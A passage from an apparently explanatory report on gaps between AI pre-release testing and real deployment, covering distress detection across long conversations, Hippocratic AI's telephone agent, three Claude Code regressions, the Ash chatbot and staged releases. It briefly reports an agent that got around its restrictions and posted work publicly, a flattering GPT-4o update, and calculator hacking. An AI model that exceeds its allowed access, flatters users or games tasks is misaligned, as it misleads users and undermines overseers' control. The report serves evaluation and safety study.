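Peart and colleagues tested whether six models respond differently when signs that a user needs help are spread across a conversation instead of appearing all at once. Working with three mental health support workers, they scripted 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version, all five signs came in the last message. In the other, the user mentioned one in passing every fifth message. Two of the support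 workers decided how strongly a model should respond in each scenario, from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside. They expected almost the same response to both versions. The table shows how often the models met their standard.

| Model | All signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
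| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning and used them without the instructions, filters and memory that a product adds, so ChatGPT itself might do better. A Claude model graded the replies and could have favoured the two Claude models, but its grades agreed closely with those one researcher gave to 80 replies.

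Both versions had 21 messages, so the experiment measures the effect of spreading out the signs, not the effect of length. Peart and colleagues cite an earlier study in which assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when the user's statements came in one prompt and in 50.0% when they came over five turns. But the single prompt also told the model to consider everything the user had said, which may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that when users keep pushing for unsafe content, the safety of the first reply does not reliably predict what happens later. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of harmful chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns chosen because the first violation came after the opening turn, so a test of opening replies alone would have missed the violations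 in all of them.

Developers now test longer conversations too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its multi-turn scenarios on suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long conversations. A score above 95% can't rise by half, so the later tests were probably much harder. These results don't measure how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use.

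The behaviour part of the checklist could have exposed this gap. An evaluator who asked how people use a chatbot would have found that some talk to it for hours and mention their problems in passing. Developers have records that could confirm this. Choosing the right test was still harder than it looks in hindsight, because the evaluator would have had to guess whether the number of messages or the spacing of the signs mattered, and some users return the next day in a new chat.

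### More than 300,000 medical calls

Bengio and colleagues cite a study that they say covers more than 300,000 real interactions with a medical AI system. The study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, evaluates a telephone agent from the company Hippocratic AI. The agent educates patients, follows up on their care and handles administrative tasks, but does not diagnose.

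Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* describes these interactions as 307,038 test calls, not calls with patients. The company hired 6,234 US nurses and doctors for them, and the paper counts 1.85 million patient calls separately. The test calls are easy to mistake for patient calls because the study's title contains the words "real-world". *Large Language Models in Healthcare and Medical Applications*, a review, also places the testing in "live environments".

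In the test calls, clinicians played patients and flagged errors. The company's nurses reviewed the flagged calls, and physicians settled the difficult ones. Over four versions of the agent, the share of correct advice rose from about 80.0% to 96.79%, 98.75% and finally 99.38%. Advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.07%, and the last version gave none that raised concerns about severe harm. The exact figures are uncertain, because *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the company, gives 93.23% for the second version instead of 96.79%.

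The study is therefore a very large pre-release test. Like the paid participants in the Oxford medical trial, the clinicians acted out someone else's symptoms. They also knew drug names and what information a nurse needs over the telephone.

Calls with patients revealed other problems, many of them in recognizing speech. The second-to-last version, which gave correct advice in 98.75% of test calls, had error rates of 15.0% when picking out the main speaker in a noisy place and 16.3% when clarifying unclear speech. Hippocratic AI says it used what it learned from patient calls to bring both rates down to about 2%. These rates measure something different from the 98.75% and can't be subtracted from it, but correct advice doesn't help a patient if it is about the wrong drug. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of software that mistakes the Spanish "sí" (yes) for the letter C.

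The checklist would have worked well for these problems. Before release, anyone planning a telephone service for American patients could have written "television in the background" under context and "Spanish speakers" under geography. The list is short because the agent has a defined purpose.

The company has also published its own figures from real calls. Mukherjee and colleagues report that reviewers checked every form the agent had filled in during a random 2.5% of calls in late 2025 and corrected at least one entry in about 0.5% of those calls. In 60% of the calls with errors, the cause was speech recognition or the surrounding software rather than the model that filled in the forms.

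### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In effect | Before release | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
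| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of tests showed no decline | Code quality fell |

The tests did predict the effect of the first change. Anthropic just misjudged how much intelligence its users would give up for speed.

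The second change was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude gradually lost track of why it had made its edits.

The third change limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools and 100 words in most final replies. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The word limits caused a 3% drop on one of them. The drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it is less likely to be due to chance. Anthropic could therefore have caught this fault before release by including an existing kind of test.

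All three gaps concern function, because they depended on settings, memory and instructions that Anthropic had built around the model. The API was unaffected, so a benchmark run through it would not have detected them. A checklist entry to test the exact product would have been good advice, and Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version.

Leaving a session for an hour and then continuing work might not have revealed the bug, though it seems an easy test in hindsight. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and Anthropic missed it even when testing versions meant for the public.

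### What case reports leave out

Each of these cases proves that a gap existed, but together they can't show how common such gaps are. The 28 disappointing deployments that Mondal and Bhardwaj examined have the same limitation, because nobody has counted the total number of deployments. Twenty-eight would be alarming out of 50 but reassuring out of 50,000. Developers also have little reason to write a detailed account of an update that worked as expected.

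Case reports also over-represent failures that people notice. Users can tell when a chatbot flatters them or a programming agent loses track of its task, but an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly ranks 40th probably never finds out. So a collection of case reports can make failure look more common than it is while leaving out some of the failures that last longest.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is a rare account of a deployment that went fairly well. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, the mental health chatbot they studied. On one benchmark of dangerous requests, Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% to 52.0% for six general-purpose models. On two other benchmarks, every model scored close to 100%, so those tests could not show which was safer.

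The researchers then used a language model to search 20,000 randomly chosen Ash conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians confirmed 80 such conversations that the product's separate safety classifier had missed. In 77 of these, the chatbot had still given the user crisis contacts.

Clinicians also read 600 random conversations to look for cases that the search might have missed. Six showed signs of risk, and Ash had given crisis contacts in all six. The researchers calculate that such failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. For a person at risk, though, the failure rate in conversations like theirs matters more, and six successes out of six are, on their own, compatible with a rate as high as 39%.

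Developers could avoid the bias of case reports by registering a forecast for every release and publishing every outcome. OpenAI's replay study comes close to this, since it includes even the bad forecast for calculator hacking.

### What monitoring adds and whom it leaves exposed

Monitoring after release shows developers inputs that no test builder would think of. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, and messages written only in this code did not trigger the safety classifier. Monitoring can also improve later tests. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives an example from medicine, where a US database of medical device incidents revealed failures linked to patients' race. Those reports influenced new guidelines on which groups to include in trials before approval.

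Monitoring reveals a fault only if the fault leaves evidence that someone recognises. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March and at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Closer monitoring also means reading more of users' conversations, which people in distress may particularly want to keep private.

While a fault is being found and confirmed, people keep using the model. If a monitor catches one in ten harmful replies, an average of nine get through before the first catch. This average is the same for rare faults, but they take longer to find. Most faults also take more than one report to confirm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the update that made the model too flattering, so even a few days exposed a great many people.

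Faults that affect only a small group of users may take the longest to discover after release, because they produce fewer complaints. If 1% of users write in a particular language, a fault that affects only them produces about a hundredth as many complaints as one that affects everyone equally. There are even fewer complaints when users don't realise that a model gave them bad advice, or are too ill to complain.

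Developers can expose fewer people to a model's failures by releasing it in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that the company first gave only to some of its staff, under monitoring. The agent behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added safeguards before restoring it. However, in one internal evaluation the agent had already got around its restrictions and posted its work on a public website. A limited release also shows only how the model behaves with the people who receive it, and OpenAI's employees are unlikely to use a model as a frightened teenager would. Nor did the small A/B test of GPT-4o prevent the full release.
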